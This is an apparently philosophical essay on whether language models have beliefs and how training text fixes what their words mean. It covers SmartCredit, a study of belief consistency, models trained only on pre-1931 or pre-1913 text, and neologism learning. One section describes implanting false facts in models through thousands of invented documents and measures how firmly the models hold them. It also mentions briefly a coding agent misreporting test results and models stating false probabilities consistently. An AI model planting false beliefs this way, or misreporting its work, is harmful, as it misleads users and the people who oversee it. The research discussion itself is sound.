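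Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to a model. A small change in the wording of a question can change the model's answer, which makes it hard to say what the model believes. They suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent, so that the one playing chess has no interest in the poem another wrote the day before. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case its shifting answers would be evidence that it lies, not that it lacks beliefs.

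The suggestion about lying could be used to defend almost any attribution of belief. If a model answers yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, someone can always say that it believes one answer and lied when it gave the other. This claim needs independent evidence of which answer was the lie. An interpreter who has only behaviour must look for that evidence in what the model does when a decision depends on the answer.

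### What a state carries information about and how it is used

According to Chalmers, most theories of how internal states get their content rely on two principles. The information principle is that a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. The use principle is that a state represents something if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing. One of his examples is a pattern that researchers found in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern occurred mainly when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge, as the information principle requires. When researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge, as the use principle requires.

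A state can satisfy one of the two principles without satisfying the other. In another experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers found where a model called GPT-J stored the location of the Eiffel Tower, and altered that part of the network so that the model placed the tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. Judged by use, the model had acquired a belief, though the altered state had never carried any information about where the tower is. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", so anyone who relies on use alone has to say how much of the expected use is enough.

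Information has a more exact definition, or rather several. Fred Dretske held that a state s carries the information that p only if, given certain background conditions,

P(p | s) = 1

Others require only that the state makes p more likely:

P(p | s) > P(p)

Suppose one patient in five has kidney disease, but three in five do among patients whose descriptions put a model into a certain state. That state carries information about kidney disease on the weaker definition but not on Dretske's.

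On either definition, the probabilities depend on which cases one counts. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, for Dretske, a state represents what it carries information about at the end of the learning period. A language model's learning period is its training, so on this view the corpus helps to fix content. In the example of the texts from before 1750, the Earth model's "water" state was correlated with facts about H₂O, through the people who wrote about it, and the Twin Earth model's state was correlated with facts about XYZ. A theorist who counts present-day cases would look instead at what the model's users are writing about. The corpus would then again be only a cause of the model's state and would not help to fix its content.

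It does not seem to matter that the model's link to the water is indirect, through writers. A barometer carries information about a coming storm although its reading neither causes the storm nor results from it, since a fall in air pressure causes both. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention a photograph of an identical twin, which shows the twin who stood in front of the camera and not the other, however alike they look. The photograph is a good comparison for anyone who thinks two identical files can differ in content.

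On the use principle, the corpus is only a cause of what a model's states mean, as long as "use" refers to what a state does inside the model and to its output. But use leaves much of that meaning undetermined, just as the pattern of true sentences about Ann, Ben and Cleo allowed six readings. Information works badly as a basis for the meaning of abstract concepts such as addition and democracy. Theorists therefore increasingly combine use and information. On a combined theory, the corpus may help determine what a model's "arthritis" is about, while only causing what the model means by "plus".

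### Training in the place of evolution

Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states caught more flies, so natural selection preserved the states. According to teleological theories, the states represent what they do because of this history. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does for a model what natural selection did for toads. Settings of the weights that reduce the prediction penalty persist and others disappear, so a setting's function is whatever it did to reduce the penalty.

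Goldstein and Levinstein think it is irrelevant that mutations are random while a training program calculates which way to move each weight, and they seem to be right. A key has a function whether a locksmith files it towards the right shape or cuts a thousand keys at random and keeps the one that turns.

The training text is then part of what makes a model's states represent anything, as it is for Coelho Mollo and Millière. They doubt that prediction alone gives most states functions that concern the world. Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic, since representing the world can help a model predict text. If keeping track of forces helps a model predict the next word of a physics textbook, training selects for doing so.

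Even if they are right, the resulting content may be less specific than an externalist would like. On the account that Goldstein and Levinstein report, the toad's state represents small, dark, moving objects, even though the toad fed on flies. Similarly, the Earth model's "water" state reduced the penalty because it tracked something that falls as rain and quenches thirst. The fact that this liquid was H₂O made no difference to any token written before 1750. So a model might need its training history to have beliefs about a liquid, even if that history doesn't settle which of the two liquids the beliefs are about.

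Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske count a state with content as a belief only if it also guides what the system does in the way that beliefs do. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed criteria for deciding when a model's internal states meet such a standard. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalism to eventually give clearer answers than interpretivism, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. For now, they conclude that models represent the world, but that the evidence that models have beliefs and desires is inconclusive.

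### SmartCredit and the rule of maximising knowledge

*Making AI Intelligible*, by Cappelen and Dever, uses as its main example an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, which assigns credit scores. Lucie applies for a mortgage and gives her bank access to her financial records and social media accounts. SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, and the bank turns her down. She wants to know what makes the number 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with its ten layers and roughly 150,000 connections, and lets her watch the calculation, but this doesn't answer her question.

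Lucie's approach might have worked with an ordinary program. Cappelen and Dever give the code of a short program that reports whether a number is prime. To test 5,009, it tries dividing by every whole number from 2 to 5,008, so anyone who can read the code can see why its output is about primes. Nothing in SmartCredit's weights shows in this way why its output is about credit. They argue that Lucie is looking in the wrong place, like someone who examines the threads of a banknote to find out why it is valuable. SmartCredit's output is a credit score because programmers trained it on millions of old cases, each with a score from a human assessor. With other training data, the same initial network could have ended up predicting people's favourite films.

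Kripke's theory, as it stands, doesn't apply to SmartCredit, because the network has never named anything and doesn't intend to use words as others do. Cappelen and Dever regard naming and such intentions as human peculiarities and look for a more abstract pattern that machines can share. They propose that SmartCredit's output is about high risk because training scored it against cases that people had labelled for high risk. For names, they borrow from Evans and say that the output is about Lucie because she is the dominant source of the information in her file, even if some of it is wrong.

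Suppose a programmer called Pat, when labelling SmartCredit's training data, mistakenly gives the label "high risk" to three people who repaid their loans. SmartCredit's output might then be about being high risk, or about being either high risk or one of those three people. Which it is depends on whether content comes from what the labelled cases really have in common or from what Pat meant by the label.

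A language model in pretraining has no such labels, but the next word plays a similar role, so the same choice arises for "arthritis" in the laymen's corpus. If the word's content comes from what the cases have in common, "arthritis" covers pains in the thigh. If its content comes from what the writers meant, Burge would say it doesn't cover them. Adapting externalism to machines therefore doesn't settle the dispute between the corpus reading and the community reading.

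The penalty formula can make a difference too. Take an applicant who really is high risk, and let p be the probability that SmartCredit gives to this. Two common penalties, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, treat large errors differently:

Brier score: 2(1 − p)², which is 1.960 if p = 0.01 and 1.996 if p = 0.001

Logarithmic score: −log₁₀ p, which is 2 if p = 0.01 and 3 if p = 0.001

The penalty for the worse error is less than 2% larger under the Brier score and 50% larger under the logarithmic score. Suppose that SmartCredit makes most of its extreme errors about bitcoin speculators, and that we interpret its output by looking for the simplest property that fits. We might decide that the output is about high risk if we measure fit by the Brier score, but that it is about being either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk borrower of some other kind if we use the logarithmic score.

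To choose between such readings, Cappelen and Dever adapt the philosopher Timothy Williamson's rule that the right interpretation is the one that maximises what the subject knows. In Williamson's example, Alex thinks he can tell people's characters from their faces. He looks at Bea and forms several beliefs about what "she" is like, which are all false of Bea but happen to be true of Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand. If the right interpretation were the one that made most of Alex's beliefs true, "she" would refer to Ceres. Under Williamson's rule "she" refers to Bea, because Alex can see her and so knows that she is in front of him.

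Cappelen and Dever instead recommend the theory of content that gives the most knowledge to the people who interpret the machine, because people attribute content to machines in order to learn things. The correct reading of SmartCredit can then depend on how many speculators apply for loans and on whether the bank lends to them.

Oddly, this rule means that two banks could run copies of the same network, with the same weights and training history, and the number 550 could mean different things at each because their lending policies differ. The rule also makes honesty hard to judge. If a system regularly called dangerous loans safe, its users would learn most by taking "safe" to mean dangerous, and on that reading the system would be telling the truth. Cappelen and Dever can reply that their rule selects a general theory of content, not a reading for each output, and that a theory based on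 training labels would still count these outputs as false. This reply works as long as the choice of theory doesn't change with the circumstances, but in their bitcoin example the choice does change.

The table shows where the corpus enters each theory. The information, use and teleological theories require that the state also play the role of a belief.

| Theory | What gives a model a belief about something | Part the corpus plays | Can models with the same weights differ in belief? |
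|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretivism (behaviour only) | The belief best explains what the model does | Cause | No |
| Interpretivism (surroundings or history count) | The same, given those further facts | Helps to fix content only if history counts | Yes |
| Information | A state correlates with the thing | Helps to fix content if the training cases count | Yes |
| Use | A state drives processing and output directed at the thing | Cause | No, unless use includes the surroundings |
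| Teleological | Training preserved a state because it tracked the thing | Helps to fix content | Yes |
| *Making AI Intelligible* | Training tied the output to the thing, on the theory that teaches interpreters most | Helps to fix content, along with present use | Yes |

### Predictors of text and players of characters

A sceptic can refuse to attribute beliefs to models at all. Shanahan denied that a bare language model has beliefs. He also warns that as models get better at mimicking human language, people are more tempted to apply words such as "knows" and "believes" to them, and that these words are philosophically loaded.

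Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reply to a cruder form of this scepticism, the claim that a chatbot is just autocomplete. They argue that being autocomplete doesn't entail being just autocomplete, in the same way that Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player, and a van Gogh is pigment in oil but also a work of art. A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever respond that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has admitted that models do these things, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

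The dilemma overlooks an option, because a sceptic can describe the output neutrally, as strings of characters, and claim to explain those. The sceptic still has to explain how the coding agent found the faulty line, and naming its training task doesn't do that. A model's mistakes are also weak evidence that it has no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever make this point by imagining aliens with perfect recall who conclude that humans have no minds because humans can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

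A harder problem is that a model can play many different characters. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, observes that if a user tells a model to act as a villain, its apparent beliefs reverse at once. If the user tells it to act as a Python interpreter (a program that runs code), it stops behaving like someone in a conversation. Congdon grants that a few preferences persist, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare, but thinks it is more useful to describe a model as predicting what would come next in a given scenario than as believing things.

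This is a good reason not to infer a model's beliefs directly from its statements, but a weaker reason to deny that it has any. Suppose a model reliably recommends the deadly mushroom when playing a poisoner and reliably warns against it when playing a doctor. To do both, the model must contain something that distinguishes deadly mushrooms from edible ones, and this is a better candidate for a belief than what either character says. This argument works for facts that both characters need, but not for matters of taste, where the poisoner and the doctor may have nothing in common.

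### Quasi-belief

One can also attribute belief-like states to models without settling whether they really believe anything. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls the systems people talk to quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme, as that of a system that believes it. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for a new word, so he doesn't have to defend it as an account of belief. He attributes quasi-beliefs to the thread of a particular conversation, not to the model as a whole. A conversation in which the user has asked the model to play a villain can therefore have different quasi-beliefs from one in which the user has asked it to play a doctor.

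Chalmers admits that it takes little to have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon objects that such a broad notion reveals little about language models in particular, and that someone must eventually determine whether they have actual beliefs. For many practical purposes, this breadth does no harm. For example, someone who suspects a coding agent of misreporting its test results wants to know whether the report agrees with whatever guides the agent's other actions, which is a question about quasi-beliefs.

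Calling a state a "quasi-belief" sets aside whether it is really a belief, but doesn't settle what it is about. If a model quasi-believes that water falls from clouds, we still have to determine whether the quasi-belief concerns H₂O or XYZ. The definition requires an "appropriate" scheme of interpretation but doesn't specify whether such a scheme takes into account where the training text came from.

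### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) tested how useful it is to attribute beliefs to models. The study gave nine models yes-or-no questions under uncertainty, in three areas with 500 cases each. In the first, the model read a profile of a patient from a US health survey who might have chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

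For each case they used 16 prompts. One asked for a probability as a number, and two asked the model to choose from five descriptions or five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these came in matched groups of three. One prompt might tell the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Another would set the cost of missing a sick patient at nine times the cost of screening a healthy one. The last would offer a bet that gains nine points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease and the bet gains r points, accepting it pays on average when

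p × r > 1 − p, or in other words p > 1/(r + 1)

With r = 9 the threshold is 10%, so all three prompts call for the same decision.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For each decision prompt j, the chance of a "yes" rises with z:

log(P(yes) / P(no)) = αⱼ + βⱼ × log(z / (1 − z)), with βⱼ greater than 0

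Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same across cases, and each case has its own z, which stays the same across prompts. The researchers estimated α and β from one set of cases. For new cases, they then worked out z from the model's three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also used the decisions to predict the probability answers. Neither prediction could succeed if a model's answers had nothing in common.

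Both succeeded for highly capable models. Smolin and Wilder report a concordance between 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing would score 0.5. The predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models did much worse. For the best models, the method remained accurate even for a way of framing the decision, or a whole subject area, that was not used in the fitting. Adding a second hidden number hardly improved the predictions, so one seems to be enough.

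Asking the model directly also worked well. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the model's other answers combined. Weaker models' stated probabilities were a poorer guide. Their decisions also depended on the wording, and they often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models. The strongest models' results are encouraging for anyone who wants to find out what a model believes, though these tests gave models no obvious incentive to mislead.

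Another experiment, by Smolin and Wilder, bears on whether beliefs belong to the model or to the conversation. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case was due to which piece of reasoning came before them. Yet answers that followed one piece usually still helped to predict answers that followed another. So Chalmers's threads do differ from one another, but conversations with the same model also have a good deal in common.

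These results are good evidence that attributing degrees of belief to capable models predicts what they do, at least for single decisions of this kind. An interpretivist can count that as evidence of belief, and anyone can count it as evidence of quasi-belief. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything. SmartCredit might well pass a similar test, since a bank could base 16 different decisions on one credit score. The test also can't establish sincerity, because a model that consistently stated and acted on a false probability would look just as coherent as an honest one.

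Finding z does not settle what it is a belief about. Suppose that doctors in two communities draw the boundaries of "chronic kidney disease" differently, as in the "arthritis" example, and that developers in both communities end up with identical models. Smolin and Wilder's method would find the same z for each patient in both models, apart from random variation. But if the community determines what the words mean, a z of 0.7 is confidence in a different diagnosis for each model.

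## What happens to beliefs and meanings when the training text is changed

Researchers can change a real model's training text and see how its answers change, though they can't compare the matching models from Earth and Twin Earth. Some have trained models only on old books and newspapers. Others have added thousands of invented documents that present a false claim as true, or taught a model a single new word without changing the rest of the model. All of these changes affect the models' answers, but it is often harder to tell whether a model's beliefs have changed or the meanings of its words have.

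### Models trained only on old text

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States. For comparison, they used the same design and amount of computation to train a "modern twin" on text from today's web.

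TypewriterLM is smaller, and its training text ends earlier. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained its 7.24 billion weights on a corpus of 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. A group of economic historians in Zurich trained the Ranke-4B models, which have 4 billion weights each, on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946.

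Telling a modern model to answer as if the year were 1913 would be much cheaper than training a new one, but Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that this cannot fully work, because no prompt removes what a model has already learned about later events. They compare the model to a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 and cannot forget the war that followed.

Keeping later text out of the corpus is also difficult, because a library may have recorded the wrong date for a book or a modern editor may have added a preface. The talkie team filtered out documents using a program that looked for word sequences typical of later writing. Luo and colleagues deleted library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes.

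Post-training can also introduce modern influences into a model trained on historical text. The talkie team first used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the model's answers. After this stage, an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word in a training answer, apart from common words such as "the" and "this", to occur in the historical passage it was based on.

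Some later knowledge got through anyway. The earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-weight version has some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM correctly dated the Czechoslovak republic to 1918. Luo and colleagues found a likely source in a series of reports on American mineral resources. The catalogue gave the whole series the date of its first volume, 1882, so the filter let later volumes through.

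To measure the leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events. A model passed the strict test if it gave the right year and some correct detail that was not in the question. No model passed on more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff, or more than 0.9% on a looser test that ignored the year. These rates suggest little leakage, but they are probably too low. The models also failed on most events before their cutoffs, so they may contain later facts that they didn't produce. On the strict test, the chat version of talkie passed on 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and the better chat version of TypewriterLM passed on 6.2%.

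### How their answers differ from a modern model's

Both teams measured how improbable their models found descriptions of historical events. The usual unit is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes

Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. The average number of bits per byte rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues got a similar result with their own list of events. The basic version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before the cutoff and 1.60 for events after it. Over a 60-character description, this difference is about 22 bits, which makes the text millions of times less probable. The averages for Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed roughly level across the centuries.

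The historical models may have assigned low probabilities to descriptions of these events partly because the descriptions contained unfamiliar words. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and placed older and newer words in matching sentences. For the largest model, the newer words were about 3.1 bits per byte more surprising than the older ones, a gap that two modern Polish models did not show. So the event tests mix at least two effects, how probable the event is under the model and whether the words describing it appeared in the training text.

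The style of a question can also affect how well a model answers it. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite 2,048 questions from a test about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of around 1800. Someone baking cookies, for example, might instead bake biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. The activities were much the same, so most of this change presumably came from the language.

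A model can also imitate a period's writing style without being limited to what people knew then. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on diaries, textbooks, trial records and other texts published between 1831 and 1930. When models picked the missing words in a passage by assigning them the highest probability, talkie was right 39.5% of the time and its modern twin 18.2%. But when models wrote their own answers, commercial models did better than any model trained only on historical text. We should therefore be careful about inferring that a model holds a period's beliefs because it writes in that period's style.

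In conversation, talkie can sound like someone from between the wars. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks…*, its answer was that there would be no second world war, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it added that a spark might set off a conflagration at any moment. This is odd because some details of the Second World War leaked into the model. Either those details are too isolated to affect its answers about the future, or it has learned a way of talking about peace that doesn't draw on everything it contains.

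The model talkie also does not consistently answer as if it were 1930. The essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie sometimes names Herbert Hoover as the current president and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. It describes talkie as a free-floating index of ideas from across the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* reports that David Duvenaud, one of talkie's developers, thinks it cannot yet work out its own cutoff date. If talkie has beliefs, it probably has no settled belief about what year it is, and "there will be no war" is hard to evaluate without one.

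Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, used talkie in an experiment on how people today see the past. They warn that talking to such a model does not establish what people at the time believed, and that no available modern model differs from a historical one in its cutoff date alone. Even talkie and its modern twin differ in subject matter and in text quality, since the old pages had to be scanned. In tests by the talkie team, training on uncorrected scans was only 30% as efficient as training on human-transcribed text, though simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 closed only about half of the gap.

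### "Computers eat lunch"

In 1930 a computer was usually a person who did calculations for a living. When a user asked talkie about the computers of the future, its answer described a steady office job with a comfortable income and hours from ten to six. The answer defined "digital computers" as those who worked with their fingers alone.

Suppose talkie outputs "Computers eat lunch" and "There will be no second world war." Both sentences look false today. The first is true if "computer" means a person who calculates, so talkie has made no mistake, and someone who disagrees with it has misunderstood the word. The second is a mistake about the world, because "war" meant the same thing in 1930 as it does now. If the model has meanings and beliefs at all, the older text gave it a different meaning for "computer" and a false belief about whether there would be another world war.

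W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson both thought that no sharp line separates differences in meaning from differences in belief. Davidson considered someone trying to interpret a speaker. The interpreter can find out which sentences the speaker accepts, but her acceptance depends on both what the sentences mean to her and what she believes. The interpreter is like someone who knows the area of a rectangle and wants to know its sides. An area of 12 could come from sides of 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, since a change in one side can make up for a change in the other.

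Davidson's example involves two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in the position of the smaller mast. A ketch sails past and a companion calls it a handsome yawl. He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may have seen it correctly and use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. His remark fits both explanations, so the interpreter has to look at what else he says about boats. Davidson held that an interpreter must assume that most of a speaker's beliefs are true, by the interpreter's own standards, and choose meanings to fit. Without that assumption, the interpreter could make any meaning fit by attributing strange enough beliefs to the speaker.

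Reinterpreting "computer" works well. If the word means an electronic machine in talkie's output, talkie believes that machines draw salaries, keep office hours and calculate on their fingers. If it means a person, nearly all of talkie's sentences about computers make sense. Reinterpreting "war" would make talkie's output less sensible. If "world war" meant a war that starts in 1914, talkie's prediction would be true, but much of what it says about the danger of another world war would make no sense.

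Quine's more basic objection was to philosophers' long-standing division between truths that hold because of what words mean, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and truths that hold because of how the world is. He argued that nobody had explained this division without assuming it. He also held that people test their beliefs against experience as a set, not one at a time. They can keep any sentence if they give up enough others, and they may give up any sentence, even one called a definition, if that makes the rest simpler.

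"Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut. People say that physicists discovered something new about atoms when they split them, although physicists could have said that the things they had been calling atoms were not atoms after all. Most people would say that the word "computer" changed its meaning, although they could have said that engineers discovered computers that were not people. In both cases people gave up a sentence they had once treated as obvious, and it is hard to find anything in either sentence that made one a discovery and the other a change of meaning.

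Some of talkie's statements are hard to classify as either a false belief or a difference in word meaning. When a user asked whether electrical machines would ever do the work of computers, talkie answered that the chance was remote and that people would always have to check the results. This could be a false prediction about machines, or it could partly reflect what "computer" meant. A practical test is to restate the claim without the disputed word. "No machine will ever do long calculations that people can rely on without checking" is still false, so talkie seems mostly to be wrong about machines. But "Computers eat lunch" becomes "people who calculate for a living eat lunch", and the disagreement disappears. The test assumes that "machine", "people" and "calculate" have kept their meanings, so it doesn't refute Quine, but it is good enough for many ordinary purposes.

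Asking the model for a definition is of limited help, because an interpreter still has to sort meaning from belief in the answer. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM what nine words meant. For "train" it described passenger or freight cars behind a locomotive, and for "matches" it gave matching things in competition, not sticks for lighting a fire. It also defined a wheel as a circular disk that a locomotive turns. Nobody in 1913 used "wheel" only for trains, and the corpus must be full of references to carts and mills. The definition is therefore best read as a poor answer about wheels rather than as a sign that the word means something different to the model.

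### Tracking a word through time

To try to detect changes in word meaning, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, divided English texts from 1750 to 1940 into five periods and trained a small model from scratch on 10 million words from each. In a sentence about a railway town, the earliest model gave the word "station" a much lower probability than did the models trained on text from after railways had spread.

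They also took a modern model, Llama 3, and trained a separate copy further on each of the same five sets of text. These copies wrote more fluently but kept some modern word meanings. Even the copy trained on text from 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" first in a sentence that called for the place where officials keep towed cars. Training a modern model further on a small amount of old text does not remove the modern meanings, which supports training historical models from scratch.

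In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) trained a model on American text from 1990 to 2019, with every document labelled by year. They then blanked out "cell" in many sentences and looked at which other words the model would put there. For the 1990s, these were words such as "tissue", "bone" and "cage". By the 2000s, they included "flip", "camera" and "smart", all of which can come before "phone".

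Another of Duderstadt and Helm's examples suggests that a word's substitutes can change without its meaning changing, contrary to what they assume. They blanked out the name in "President ___ made a speech today" and, after correcting for the model's strong preference for Obama, found that the most likely name followed the presidents' actual terms. Clinton's successors can take his place in that sentence without changing the meaning of "President" or "Clinton". New meanings and new events both appear in text as changes in which words occur together, and a model that learns from that text gets no label distinguishing them.

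### Implanting a false fact

Models trained on old text differ from modern ones in many ways, so researchers can isolate the effect of a single change more easily by taking a trained model and changing one fact. In *Believe It or Not*, the standard example of such a change is that people bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

The researchers first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the false fact is true, including its background and consequences. A language model then used this description to write and revise many kinds of documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook chapters. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. Without precautions such as adding the web pages, the trained model brought up the false fact in answers to unrelated questions.

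They compared this method with two others. One was to give the model a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written. The other was to alter directly the weights that seemed to store the fact, as in the experiment that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. They ran the comparison on 24 false facts in four groups:

| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 |
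| An event the training text covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The study measures the depth of a belief in three ways. The first is how widely the model uses the implanted claim. A model that has accepted the higher baking temperature should use it when writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in a commercial bakery or estimating what bakeries spend on oven maintenance. The second is whether the belief persists when challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the claim was true, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.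 The third is whether the model's activations for the implanted claim resemble those for true claims, which the researchers tested with probes.

Altering the weights directly generally worked badly. Prompted models used the false fact widely but often gave it up under pressure. Models trained on invented documents also used it widely but usually held on to it, and some tried to convince their opponent with details from the invented world. These models' activations for the claim also often resembled those for true statements. In a further test with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, more reasoning did not generally make the model give up the implanted facts.

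The obvious falsehoods were the exception. The model trained on the gravity documents used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as the mistake when the researchers asked what was wrong with a text that stated it. Whether it believed the law therefore depended on how they asked. Probes could also distinguish implanted claims of this kind from true ones.

This roughly fits Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience at its edges. People readily revise a belief near the edge, such as what a golfer did in 2022, but changing one near the centre would force changes in many others. An inverse cube law of gravity would affect the orbits of the planets, the length of a year and most of the physics in textbooks. The invented description of each false world was partly meant to deal with such consequences in advance. A simpler explanation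 is that the original corpus contained far more text against the false law of gravity than against the false story about the golfer. The two explanations are hard to separate because claims that support a lot of other knowledge also appear in a lot of text.

If a model is trained on documents that say to bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, we could say that it now believes cakes need a hotter oven, or that it now uses "450 °F" to mean what "350 °F" used to mean. The first description is clearly better, since the model presumably still gives the boiling point of water as 212 °F. But suppose that researchers implanted more and more temperatures that were 100 degrees too high, until the model gave every Fahrenheit temperature that way. It would then be natural to say that the model was using a different scale with the same name, though no single document would have turned its false beliefs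 into a new meaning. Someone who thinks that a word's meaning consists of all the inferences people draw with it might say that the meaning changed slightly with the first document, but that view implies that people who disagree about cakes mean slightly different things by "cake".

Externalists have another way to tell a changed belief from a changed meaning. If "°F" in the model's output means what it means among the people who wrote the original corpus, a model that puts the boiling point of water at 312 °F is wrong, however consistent it is. The same view explains why physicists who split the atom were talking about the same thing as earlier physicists who thought it was indivisible. Someone still has to judge whether the invented documents misuse the community's word or introduce a new one with the same spelling.

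### A word that makes answers short

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, made a much smaller change. They added a new token to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and put it into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They then adjusted only the token's embedding, the vector the model starts from when it reads the token, so that the model became more likely to give a chosen kind of answer.

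One of these tokens stood for single-sentence answers. It cut Gemma's answers to the test questions from an average of about 43 sentences to almost one. Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model for synonyms of the token, and it listed "absence", "no" and, more surprisingly, "lack", among others. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's answers fell to about 16 sentences on average. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, it listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and added "Repeat." The same word also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

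Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated to the new word but that has a similar effect on models. This example is not typical. Across seven new words, the model's best single-word synonym produced on average 39% of the intended change in behaviour, compared with 83% for longer descriptions and 92% for the new words themselves. For a new word that stood for incorrect answers, the model's description was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". This is not quite what "incorrect" means, but putting the description into the request made the model's answers even worse than the training examples.

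It is unclear how foreign this use of "lack" is to people. "Give me a lack answer" isn't grammatical English, but a person trying to interpret it might also guess that the answer should lack something, such as length. We would have to test the synonym on people to find out whether it works only for machines.

Even if "lack" makes Gemma's answers shorter, it doesn't follow that the word means "brief" in Gemma's vocabulary. A word's effect can differ from its meaning, as when reading "lemon" makes someone's mouth water. Gemma presumably still writes that a plant died from lack of water. On the use principle, the meaning of "lack" depends on everything the word does in the model, and shortening answers in one odd phrase is a small part of that. On the view that models inherit their words from the writers of the corpus, "lack" means what it meant to those writers, and its effect on the length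 of answers is a quirk of the network.

The new token differs because no writer ever used it, so it has no earlier reference to inherit. Any meaning it has came from 2,100 training examples, from the researchers' purpose in choosing them, or from both. In practice, the examples fit the purpose closely enough that nobody had to decide between them. The two could support different meanings if all the short answers also shared a feature the researchers had not noticed, such as a cheerful tone.

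### What changing the text cannot settle

These experiments are further evidence of causal dependence, but they don't settle whether the dependence is also constitutive, because the models' internal states changed along with the text. The same was true of the false facts that Sutradhar and Roger implanted. Talkie and its twin have different weights throughout, training on the invented documents about cakes changed Llama's weights, and even the new word added an embedding to Gemma.

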